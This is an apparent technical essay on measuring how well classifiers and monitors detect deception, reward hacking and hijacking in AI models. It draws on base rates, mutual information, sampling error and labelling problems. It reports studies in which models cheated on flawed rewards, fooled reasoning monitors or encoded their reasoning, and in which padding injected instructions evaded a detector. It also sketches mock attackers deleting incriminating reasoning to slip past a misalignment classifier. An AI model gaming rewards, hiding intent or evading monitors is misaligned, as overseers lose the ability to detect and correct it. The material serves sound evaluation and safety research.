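Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used the same ideas to study monitors that read a model's reasoning but not its final output. The property they want to detect is a fact about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt, and prove that the gain in accuracy from the reasoning satisfies

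0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 × I(property; reasoning | prompt)),

with information measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). They also split up what the reasoning reveals about the output:

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = I(property; reasoning | prompt) + I(output; reasoning | property, prompt).

If the reasoning contains no information about the output, both terms on the right are zero and the monitor gains nothing from reading it. Information about the output is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because all of it may be in the last term. For example, reasoning that determines a program's variable names contains a lot of information about the output but may contain none about whether the program cheats.

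Information about the property itself may not raise accuracy either. Suppose a monitor gets the same amount of information from a model's reasoning as from a loose flag at a 1% base rate, which is 0.033 bits or 0.023 nats. The formula gives an upper limit of 21 percentage points on the accuracy gain. The actual gain is zero because a loose flag doesn't change the best guess, and even a perfect monitor could gain only one point. For rare properties, the upper limit is too high to be very useful.

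Both results assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. Deception often depends on intent as well, which may be visible only in the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the property belongs to the model or its internal process.

### Why real monitors do worse than ideal ones

A real monitor can fall short of the ideal in two ways. It may fail to infer the output from the reasoning, for example because the model reasons in a code the monitor can't read. It may also misjudge whether a known output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the first failure the information gap and the second elicitation error. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)), with both terms in nats.

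Using a copy of the monitored model as the monitor removes the information gap because the copy interprets the reasoning the same way the original does. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now because models are still poor at hiding reasoning in code.

If the property depends only on the prompt and output, the data-processing inequality implies that an ideal monitor does at least as well with the output as with the reasoning. Real monitors sometimes do better with the reasoning, because it can state explicitly what a limited monitor would struggle to infer from a finished program. The reasoning can therefore contain more usable information for such a monitor without contradicting the inequality.

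### Training models to keep their reasoning informative

Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks that could be solved honestly or by cheating. In the coding task, a program could pass by handling only the two tests the model had seen. In the mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even a meaningless one.

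They compared three rewards. The first was for the task alone. The second added a bonus when a monitor, also a Qwen model, classified the reasoning as free of cheating. The third also rewarded outputs that were easier to predict from their own reasoning than from the average of 16 attempts at the same prompt. This difference estimates how much information the reasoning provides about the output. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. Its final column, calculated from the cheating rates, is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

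| Task and reward | Estimated information (nats) | Outputs that cheat | Monitor accuracy | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task only | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Coding: with monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| Coding: with monitor and information | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics: task only | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| Mathematics: with monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
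| Mathematics: with monitor and information | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean: task only | 0.019 | 85.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean: with monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean: with monitor and information | 0.059 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

(True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate of it can.)

In mathematics and Lean, the monitor failed even when training did not reward or penalize the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that exploited the flaw in the reward. Rewarding them for passing the monitor made the problem worse.

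The information reward reduced cheating. In the coding task, the share of programs that also passed a hidden test rose from 25% to 71%. Repeating the Lean experiment with a Gemma model gave a similar result, with cheating in 18% of outputs, compared with 83% for the task reward alone.

The claim that this reward also keeps models easy to monitor has less support, because it rests largely on accuracy. With the information reward, the monitor barely beats the best constant answer in coding and falls below it in the other two tasks. In mathematics, it misclassifies 5.7% of outputs, although only 1.3% involve cheating. Even if it caught every case, only about 18% of its flags would be correct. Its accuracy is high mainly because cheating has become rare. In the first row, the monitor is 92.5% accurate because nearly every program cheats, even though the reasoning provides almost no information.

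A further experiment shows most directly that information isn't enough. The researchers rewarded a smaller Qwen model for solving equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning, and the monitor rejected nearly all of it. With that reward, one of five runs produced legible reasoning and stopped misleading the monitor, and three produced a mixture of omissions and deliberate-looking mistakes that the model ignored in its answer. The remaining run produced heavily encoded reasoning. It had by far the highest estimated information of all the runs, and the monitor still rejected almost everything. The estimate uses the model's own ability to predict its output, so it counts information that only the model can read. (The encoded reasoning also ruined the model's performance on the equations.)

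Models could also earn the information reward by copying the answer into their reasoning. In the Lean task, the full output appeared word for word in 53% of reasoning traces, and in none when the researchers rewarded only faithful translations. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every task, so copying doesn't explain the monitoring results. But copying may increase when models know how they are graded. When the researchers told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of its reasoning traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%.

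### Total variation and evaluation without ground truth

All these calculations need to compare verdicts with the truth. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use the data-processing inequality to evaluate AI systems when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two models summarise the same article. If one distorts its summary without access to the other's, the distortion can't increase the information the two summaries share. Low shared information is therefore a sign that a model has left out or altered something.

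The measurement uses a language model, which is shown two responses and asked whether both come from the same source. In matching pairs they do, while mixed pairs combine responses to different sources. The score is Youden's J for the model's answers, with matching pairs as the positive class. This score is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of matching and mixed pairs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible pair.

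Total variation was chosen over ordinary mutual information because of what can be proved from a finite sample. If nothing is known about the distribution of responses, the amount of mutual information that can be certified from N pairs grows only with the logarithm of N, while total variation can be certified almost up to its maximum of 1. This is an advantage for long texts, which may share hundreds of bits. But a yes-or-no flag can never provide more than 1 bit, and the limit on mutual information is already several bits with a handful of samples, so this is no reason to prefer total variation for a flag.

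Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on translation, summarisation and peer review, with about 30 ways of responding in each of ten datasets, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. The two groups' average scores differed clearly in all ten datasets. When the same language model judged which response was better without seeing the source, its judgments clearly favoured the faithful responses in only four datasets, and on peer reviews they favoured the lazy or misleading ones.

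Classifying individual pairs was harder. The AUROC for distinguishing pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one faithful and one problematic response was between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine datasets and 0.54 for peer reviews. These values are too low for flagging rare cases one at a time, though averages over many pairs can still rank models.

Robertson and Koyejo also made superficial changes to the responses, such as changing capitalisation or inserting tags. On one dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while a judge with access to the source scored between 0.54 and 0.67. But all four kinds of change raised the total variation score. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a model that distorts its own response. Patterns added to both responses can make them look more alike. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test attackers who deliberately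 maximise this overlap. They also stress that the method measures agreement with other models, not correctness, so two models that repeat the same falsehood can score well.

### Total variation for a single flag

When the truth is available, an evaluator can apply total variation to the property and the flag. She compares the probability of each of the four outcomes with what it would be if flags had nothing to do with deception. For hits, the difference is

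base rate × TPR − base rate × (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR) = base rate × (1 − base rate) × (TPR − FPR).

The other three differences have the same size, because any excess of hits means equally many fewer misses and false alarms, and equally many more correct passes. Half the sum of the four is

total variation = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × Youden's J,

for any classifier that is at least as good as chance. At a fixed base rate, total variation therefore ranks classifiers exactly as J does, and has the same preference for the loose threshold when deception is rare.

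| At a 1% base rate | Mutual information | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Three bands | 0.0452 bits | 0.0168 |
| Loose threshold | 0.0332 bits | 0.0168 |
| Strict threshold | 0.0315 bits | 0.0099 |

Measured by total variation, the loose threshold loses no information. Total variation depends on which scores make deception more likely and how often they occur in each class, but it doesn't increase when strong evidence for deception is kept separate from weak evidence. The high and middle bands both make deception more likely, so merging them doesn't change total variation, even though a reviewer can no longer tell transcripts with an 83.5% probability of deception from those with 7.6%.

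## Test data, labels and sampling error

All the calculations so far treated the true and false positive rates as known. An evaluator has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled transcripts, and when deception is rare, a random sample contains very few positives. She can deal with this in five steps:

1. Define the population in which the classifier will run.
2. Collect positives and negatives separately, so that there are enough of each.
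3. Estimate the TPR from the positives and the FPR from the negatives.
4. Combine the two rates at several plausible base rates.
5. Report an interval with every result.

### Finding enough positives

An evaluator should define the population by product, period and unit (a response, a turn or a whole run), because the base rate depends on all three. Labelling a random sample from that population is the most direct way to find positives, but it becomes too expensive as the base rate falls. To find 50 deceptive transcripts, the evaluator would have to label about 5,000 transcripts at a base rate of 1% and 50,000 at 0.1%. At the rate Williams and colleagues found for calculator hacking, finding 50 would require labelling about 142,000.

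Because positives are rare in deployment, evaluators use enriched samples, in which they are much more common. The positives that are easiest to obtain come from outside deployment, for example from tests that provoke deception or from models that researchers trained to misbehave. The true positive rate is then measured on those transcripts, and deception in deployment may be easier or harder to detect.

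The evaluator can also find positives in real traffic by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring transcripts, then weighting each label by the number of transcripts it represents. In the worked example, she could label all 599 transcripts in the high band, 1,000 of the 5,251 in the middle band and 2,000 of the 94,150 in the low band. She would expect to find 500, 76 and 2 deceptive transcripts respectively. Each one in the low band represents 47 transcripts, so finding two gives an estimate of 94 misses at the loose threshold, with a 95% interval of 11 to 340. Even after 3,599 labels, and with the 900 hits taken as known, the TPR could be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Counting misses precisely takes many labels because they are scattered among a huge number of transcripts that look harmless.

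### Recombining the rates

The fourth step puts the measured rates and a chosen base rate into the formulas for precision and mutual information. This assumes that the error rates within each class are the same in the test and in deployment. Huang and colleagues' data only partly support their unqualified claim that the TPR and FPR, unlike precision, carry over from one set of data to another. Their program detected 90% of central-bank statements, but only 68% of employment reports and 66% of inflation reports.

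Suppose an evaluator tests the loose threshold on 50 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, and it flags 45 of the deceptive ones and 50 of the honest ones. The estimates are 90% and 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives 95% intervals of 79–96% for the TPR and 3.8–6.5% for the FPR. These lead to the following ranges:

| Base rate | Precision | Mutual information | Share of uncertainty removed |
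|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% (11–20%) | 0.033 bits (0.023–0.041) | 41% (29–51%) |
| 0.1% | 1.8% (1.2–2.4%) | 0.0034 bits (0.0024–0.0042) | 30% (21–37%) |

The lower end of each range combines the lowest TPR with the highest FPR, and the upper end does the reverse. The two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off, so the ranges are somewhat too wide. A calculation that allows for this gives a precision of 12–19% at a 1% base rate.

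An evaluator who mainly cares about precision should label more negatives, while one who cares about mutual information should look for more positives. At a 1% base rate, uncertainty in the FPR alone gives a precision range of 12% to 19%, while uncertainty in the TPR alone gives 14% to 16%. For mutual information, uncertainty in the TPR matters more, giving a range of 0.026 to 0.038 bits, compared with 0.030 to 0.036 bits for the FPR.

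An unknown base rate can add more uncertainty about precision than the sampling error in either interval. Precision is at least 11% in the first row and at most 2.4% in the second. An average of the two would describe neither population, so the evaluator should report the rows separately.

Reweighting also makes better use of scarce positives than discarding some of them to imitate a low base rate. In an earlier version of the study behind *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) discarded positives until attacks made up 2% of the test data, and the interval for one detector was about two and a half times as wide as with reweighting.

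### Why a very low FPR needs 3,000 clean negatives

The same test would be far too small to evaluate the classifier at the strict threshold. If the classifier flagged 25 of the 50 deceptive transcripts and 1 of the 1,000 honest ones, the interval for the FPR would run from 0.02% to 0.56%. At a 1% base rate, precision could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 negatives, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that its FPR is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, n negatives without a false alarm support an FPR below about 3/n at the same confidence level. With one false alarm, the evaluator would need about 4,700 negatives to support the 0.1% claim.

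It is sensible to test on more negatives than the minimum, because a classifier with a true FPR of 0.05%, which is good enough, would produce no false alarms on 3,000 negatives only 22% of the time. Rarer targets also need larger tests. Calculator hacking requires an FPR below about 0.035%, so the evaluator would need about 8,600 negatives without a false alarm.

Every transcript used as a negative has to be honest. If the evaluator used 3,000 unlabelled transcripts from traffic with a 1% base rate as negatives, about 30 would be deceptive. The strict threshold would flag 15 of those and 3 honest ones, so the FPR would appear to be 0.6% instead of 0.1%. She can fix this by reading only the 18 flagged transcripts and removing the deceptive ones.

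The Wald interval, the formula most people learn first, can fail when the results contain no errors. *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* (Flater, 2019) gives the example of a medical test with one positive result, for a patient who has the disease. The test's estimated precision is 100%, and the Wald interval around that estimate has zero width. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact probabilities, runs from 3% to 100%. It stays that wide however many patients test negative, because only positive results provide evidence about precision.

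Abbasi and colleagues handle such a case well. One of their detectors flagged none of 825 negatives, which would imply 100% precision. They report instead that its FPR could be as high as 0.4%, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could be as low as 77%.

Trying many classifiers on the same small test makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. In Flater's example, someone tries 1,000 candidate tests on 10 positives and 90 negatives and wants 90% confidence of avoiding even one false discovery. A candidate that flags fewer than four cases can't meet that standard, even if all its flags are correct. A developer who picks the best of many probes or thresholds should therefore test it again on new transcripts.

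### Bias in mutual information, and the bootstrap

Mutual information calculated from raw counts is too high on average. Even if flags were unrelated to deception, a finite sample would almost always show some association by chance. Because mutual information can't be negative, these chance associations don't cancel out across samples.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the average excess for large samples as

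(r − 1) × (s − 1) / (2n) nats,

where r and s are the numbers of rows and columns in the table and n is the number of cases. For a yes-or-no property and flag, this is 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits, and the correction is simply to subtract it. In a random sample of 1,000 transcripts the excess is 0.0007 bits, about 2% of what the loose threshold provides at a 1% base rate. At a 0.1% base rate the same sample would contain about one deceptive transcript, and no correction could rescue the estimate.

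The formula assumes a random sample from the population. For the enriched test above, with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives reweighted to a 1% base rate, a similar calculation gives an excess of about 0.0002 bits. This excess is less than 1% of the estimate and far smaller than its interval, so sampling error is a larger problem than the excess for a yes-or-no classifier.

The bias becomes serious when a table has many cells. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the same correction, usually called Miller-Madow, to tables that recorded the internal states of neural networks. In well-filled tables the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. In sparse tables it averaged 3.7 bits and made some estimates negative, although the true value cannot be negative. The same problem can arise when a judge sorts transcripts into dozens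 of categories.

The evaluator can correct for the bias without a formula by randomly shuffling the labels among the transcripts, recalculating the mutual information, and repeating this many times. Shuffling removes any real connection between labels and transcripts, so the average result estimates the bias, which she subtracts from the original value. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a neuroscience study, used 100 shuffles. It reports that the correction matters most when the true information is low, as it is for rare properties, and leads to a slight underestimate when it is high.

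The ordinary bootstrap produces an interval and does not correct the estimate, although some researchers call it a "bootstrap correction". The evaluator draws 50 cases at random from the 50 positives, putting each one back before the next draw, and draws 1,000 from the 1,000 negatives in the same way. She recalculates precision and mutual information from the new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ranges that combine the worst cases are too wide, and this method avoids that problem.

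The bootstrap has two common pitfalls. If several transcripts come from the same task, their errors tend to occur together, so the evaluator should redraw whole tasks instead of single transcripts, as Abbasi and colleagues did for one of their datasets. If the original test contains no false alarms, no redrawn sample will contain any, so the bootstrap interval for the FPR has zero width. An exact bound, about 3/n, is the right choice in that case.

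### The mix of negatives

Intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the test contains the wrong kinds of cases. Abbasi and colleagues show how large that second effect can be. They tested detectors of hijacked agents, which are AI agents that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or other material they read. In eleven published evaluations of similar detectors, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

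The researchers trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector used logistic regression on which tools the agent called and how it behaved. Its AUROC was 0.879, but its precision depended heavily on which harmless runs it had to judge. Some of the harmless runs were ordinary, and others were "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for attacks:

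| Harmless runs in the population | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The benchmark's mix, with 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of negatives as on the base rate. This is true in some cases, but the base rate matters more when it is very uncertain. The most extreme change in the negatives changes the detector's precision threefold. With the benchmark's mix, the base rate would have to fall from 3.2% to 1.0% to lower precision by as much. But across the whole range of attack rates they consider, from 1% to 10%, precision rises about eightfold, from 3.9% to 31%.

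The remedy is the same as for the base rate. An evaluator can measure the FPR separately for each type of harmless transcript, estimate how common each type is in deployment, and average the FPRs using those estimates as weights. She can then recalculate the overall FPR when the traffic changes.

The study also tested whether error rates on AgentDrift carry over to a second benchmark, AgentDojo, and found that they often did not. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

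None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance. This included one that used the full text of each run and had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. It had largely learned to recognize how the AgentDrift data was generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but only 5% of attacked ones.

Attackers can also change the TPR. When the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to the hidden instructions, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, though they didn't check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent. Their evidence comes from one pair of benchmarks, and the second had only 392 harmless runs, but it is enough to show that a narrow interval from one benchmark can entirely miss the rate on another. They recommend checking a threshold on local traffic before trusting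 its alerts. This is practical for the FPR because, when attacks are rare, the share of local traffic that a detector flags is close to its FPR or above it.

### Training with a handful of positives

A developer can't fairly test a classifier on the same positives she used to train it, so when she has only a few, each one she trains on leaves fewer for testing. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports encouraging results for training. The study trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with as few as one positive example. With one to ten positives, using many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) rather than a balanced training set raised detection at a 1% FPR by an average of 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty across the five best probes.

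Doubling the number of positives with new spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, the probes got worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style. The large number of negatives also lowered detection of spam in text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, by 3 points.

However, the study measured these gains on a balanced test set, so its researchers had plenty of positives to test on. A developer with only three real cases of sabotage could train a probe on them but would have none left to measure how well it works. If she found three more and the probe caught all of them, the exact 95% interval for its TPR would still run from 29% to 100%. A developer who can train a probe reliably on a handful of positives therefore still needs many more to test it.

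### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Everything above assumes that someone can tell which transcripts are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that evaluators lack examples they can confidently label for strategic deception, because the label depends on what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

The first difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A poker player deceives strategically because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to conclude, whereas a stick insect misleads predators without doing anything and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can test this by changing what the audience knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, but each behaviour needs a separate investigation.

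Role-play is another difficulty. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a story, describing its posture and voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to mislead anyone. When they asked several Google models how plausible such prompts were, most models rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than real developers' prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have made the models suspicious.

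A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. After a MASK prompt, though, simply asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, its false claim is sincere, and an evaluator who labels it a lie adds an error to the test set.

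The obvious ways around these problems help only partly:

- Written reasoning can reveal an intention to deceive, but labels based on it count all unwritten deception as honest. A classifier that merely spots talk of deception would then score well.
- Knowing falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes.
- Training a model to hold a chosen belief leaves the evaluator with the task of checking whether it really does.
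- Agents at work provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words, but there are also more innocent explanations for what they do.
- Detectors trained on simple deception may turn out to work on strategic deception. Without labelled examples of it, nobody can check.

A TPR measured on today's benchmarks may therefore differ from the TPR for strategic deception, though it doesn't follow that deception detectors fail. This caveat applies to the dishonesty results in the few-positives study, which come from MASK. The problem is much smaller for properties that leave a record. If a coding assistant reports that it ran some tests, the evaluator can check the log without a theory of the assistant's motives.

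When some positives are in dispute, the evaluator should report the TPR with and without them. Suppose 40 of the 50 positives in the worked test are disputed because they might be role-play. A classifier that caught 45 of the 50 could have caught all 40 disputed cases and only 5 of the 10 undisputed ones. Its TPR would then be 90% overall but only 50% on the undisputed cases, which matter most.

### Misalignment classifiers

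The same problem affects classifiers for intentional misalignment, meaning actions that a model takes although it knows its developer forbids them. It also undermines stress tests, in which a team of mock attackers searches for bad behaviour that the classifier misses. These tests work when a computer can verify the outcome, such as a secret file being copied out of a sandbox, but no such check exists for intent.

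Suppose a coding agent leaves out a permission check and writes in its reasoning that this will let it escape later. That transcript is clearly misaligned. To evade the classifier, the mock attackers would start by deleting the incriminating sentence. The transcript would then show only code with a missing check, which an honest but careless agent could also have written. The attackers' search therefore tends to end in transcripts that no one can label, and when the classifier passes one of these, it isn't clear that it has made a mistake.

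For this reason, evaluators can test a monitor more rigorously if it is meant to prevent a specific harm than if it is meant to recognise bad intent. A misalignment classifier can still be worth running. Reviewers can read what it flags and estimate its precision from the clear cases, but its TPR will remain uncertain, especially for models that try to hide their intentions.

### How a small labelling error swamps a rare property

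Even when every transcript has a correct label in principle, the people or models assigning labels make mistakes, and at a low base rate even a small error rate can ruin a test. Suppose a labeller goes through all 100,000 transcripts in the worked example and is right about 99% of the deceptive ones and 99% of the honest ones. She correctly labels 990 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts, but she also labels 990 of the 99,000 honest ones as deceptive, so half of the 1,980 transcripts she labels deceptive are honest.

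If her mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's, this is what she would measure:

| | Loose, true value | Loose, measured | Strict, true value | Strict, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 47.5% | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 16.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Mutual information | 0.033 bits | 0.021 bits | 0.032 bits | 0.025 bits |
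| Share of uncertainty removed | 41% | 15% | 39% | 18% |

The measured TPR is about half the true value, because the classifier correctly passes most of the honest transcripts that the labeller called deceptive. The strict threshold also appears more informative than the loose one, when it is actually less informative. On a balanced test set, only 1% of the transcripts that the same labeller called deceptive would be honest, and the loose threshold's measured TPR would be 89%.

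Labelling mistakes can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the labeller is a language model that tends to misclassify the same honest transcripts as the classifier does, the loose threshold might flag all 990 mislabelled transcripts. The measured TPR would then be 95%, and the measured precision would be 32%, twice the true precision.

The base rate is just as vulnerable. The labeller finds 1.98% of transcripts deceptive. If she knows that she is wrong 1% of the time on each class, she can recover the true base rate:

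(0.0198 − 0.01) / (1 − 2 × 0.01) = 1%.

But the same calculation would give 1.5% if she believed her error rate was 0.5%, and less than 0.1% if she believed it was 1.9%. An evaluator would need to know the labeller's error rate very precisely to estimate the frequency of a rare property this way.

Rechecking the positives is a much better use of effort. If a second labeller with the same error rate independently checks only the 1,980 transcripts marked as deceptive, she will confirm about 980 that are truly deceptive and 10 that are honest. This adds 2% to the labelling work and reduces the share of wrong positives from 50% to 1%. It removes careless mistakes but does little for ambiguous transcripts, such as possible role-play, because whatever misled the first labeller is likely to mislead the second.

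## From flagged transcripts to a conclusion about the model

At the loose threshold, an evaluator learns 0.033 bits about a transcript from its verdict, assuming she already knows how often the model deceives. She doesn't know that rate if she is still trying to find out whether the model deceives at all. Over 100,000 transcripts, the verdicts provide 3,324 bits about which transcripts are deceptive. Whether the model ever deceives is a yes-or-no question with at most 1 bit of entropy, so the information about it has to be calculated separately.

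### Adding up evidence over transcripts

Suppose the model either deceives in 1% of its transcripts or never does. At the loose threshold, the classifier flags 5.85% of transcripts in the first case and 5% in the second, where every flag is a false alarm. At the strict threshold, it flags 0.60% and 0.10%, respectively.

Each verdict is now evidence about the model. Its strength is again the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but the two models' flag rates replace the TPR and FPR. If the deceptive model's flag rate is q and the clean model's is p, a flag provides log₂(q / p) bits of evidence for deception and a pass provides log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)), which is negative. If the model really is the deceptive one, a share q of its transcripts get flags, so the average evidence per transcript is

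D = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is the relative entropy between the two models' verdicts. The same quantity measured earlier how far one result moved the evaluator's beliefs about a transcript. Here it measures how fast evidence builds up against the wrong hypothesis about the model:

- loose threshold: 0.0585 × 0.2265 − 0.9415 × 0.01297 = 0.0010 bits
- strict threshold: 0.00599 × 2.583 − 0.99401 × 0.00722 = 0.0083 bits

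| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a single transcript | 0.033 bits | 0.032 bits |
| Evidence about the model from a flag | +0.23 bits | +2.58 bits |
| Expected evidence about the model per transcript | 0.0010 bits | 0.0083 bits |
| Transcripts needed, on average, to move from even odds to 99 to 1 | about 6,400 | about 800 |

The thresholds nearly tied on single transcripts, but the strict one provides evidence about the model eight times as fast. In 1,000 transcripts, the loose threshold would flag about 58 from the deceptive model and 50 from the clean one, and chance moves each count by about 7. The strict threshold would flag about 6 and 1. Missing half of the deceptive transcripts does little harm because the model will produce more, whereas false alarms hide the difference between the models. Saving all three score bands helped considerably with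 single transcripts, but here it raises the evidence only to 0.0085 bits per transcript.

The evidence from each transcript falls much faster than the rate of deception. If the deceptive model deceives in 0.1% of transcripts, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes about 43,000 transcripts at the strict threshold and about 600,000 at the loose one.

All these figures assume that the transcripts are independent, that the evaluator knows the clean model's false positive rate precisely, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

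### A small error in the false positive rate

If the clean model's FPR at the loose threshold is really 5.85% and not 5%, its flag rate is exactly what the evaluator expects from the deceptive model. After 10,000 transcripts, she would have about 10 bits of evidence that it is deceptive and would put the odds of deception above 1,000 to 1. Once the clean model's true FPR exceeds 5.41%, the classifier's verdicts on average count as evidence of deception, and more transcripts make her more confident in the wrong conclusion.

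At the strict threshold, the corresponding limit is 0.28%, almost three times the assumed rate. Confirming that the FPR is below the limit takes roughly 10,000 clean transcripts at the loose threshold and about 2,000 at the strict one. The test in the previous section, with 50 false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts, gave an interval of 3.8–6.5%. Since that interval contains both 5% and 5.85%, an evaluator who relies on it can't separate the two models by their loose flag rates, however many transcripts they collect. The FPR must also be measured on the model under study, because routine updates can shift a probe's FPR.

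Reading the flagged transcripts avoids much of this difficulty. One clearly deceptive transcript refutes the claim that the model never deceives, whatever the FPR. If the model deceives in 1% of transcripts, a reviewer reading the flagged ones would soon find a real case at either threshold. This works only if the reviewer can recognise deception, which is doubtful for strategic deception.

### Verdicts that repeat the same mistake

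Another verdict strengthens the evidence only if it adds new information. For AI agents that make forecasts, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) derives the rule that likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Repeated runs of one classifier on the same transcript rarely meet this condition.

Suppose 4% of honest transcripts contain something that makes the loose classifier flag them every time, such as wording that resembles a lie. Those transcripts account for most of its 5% FPR. If an evaluator runs the classifier three times on the same transcript and gets three flags, treating the runs as independent would multiply the odds of deception by 18³, or 5,832, and raise the probability from 1% to 98%. But because 4% of honest transcripts are flagged on every run, no number of runs can multiply the odds by more than 1 / 0.04, or 25, or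 raise the probability above about 20%.

The classifier can also make the same mistake on different transcripts. If 1,000 transcripts come from 100 tasks, ten per task, and verdicts within the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the number of flags is as uncertain as it would be with only about 180 independent transcripts. A mistake that affects every transcript from a model, such as wrongly flagging its writing style, doesn't average out.

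Amram (2026) tested adding up evidence in practice in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. He instructed a small language model, Olmo 3 7B, to secretly want to harm the user while acting helpfully and honestly, and had it answer everyday moral dilemmas. Filters then removed any answer that looked suspicious. Every remaining answer was harmless, so a classifier of single answers had no misbehaviour to find. To detect the secret instruction, Amram used the base model, the version before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. He calculated how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description, and took the logarithm of the ratio.

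The score of a single answer distinguished the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.62. Summing the scores of 30 answers to different questions raised the AUROC to 0.94. This is close to the 0.95 that 30 independent answers would give if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. Prompting the original model or GPT-4.1 to identify the source of the answers did no better than chance.

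The sums ranked the two sources well but greatly overstated the evidence, which an auditor who saw only a high AUROC wouldn't know. Amram compared the scores with the actual frequencies and found that the evidence was typically about 0.3 times what the score indicated. For the secretly harmful model, the sums over 30 answers also had an offset, so a sum that appeared to favour harm by odds of tens of thousands to 1 was actually neutral.

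Amram corrected most of the error by instructing the same model to follow each hypothesis in turn, then using its answers to adjust the scores. He calls this a best case, since a model that acquired a hidden aim in training may behave differently from one that follows an instruction. He also found that a harmless model can attract suspicion. When the description mentioned only a "hidden intention", answers from a model instructed to love owls usually matched it better than answers from the secretly harmful model.

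### Models that behave differently in tests

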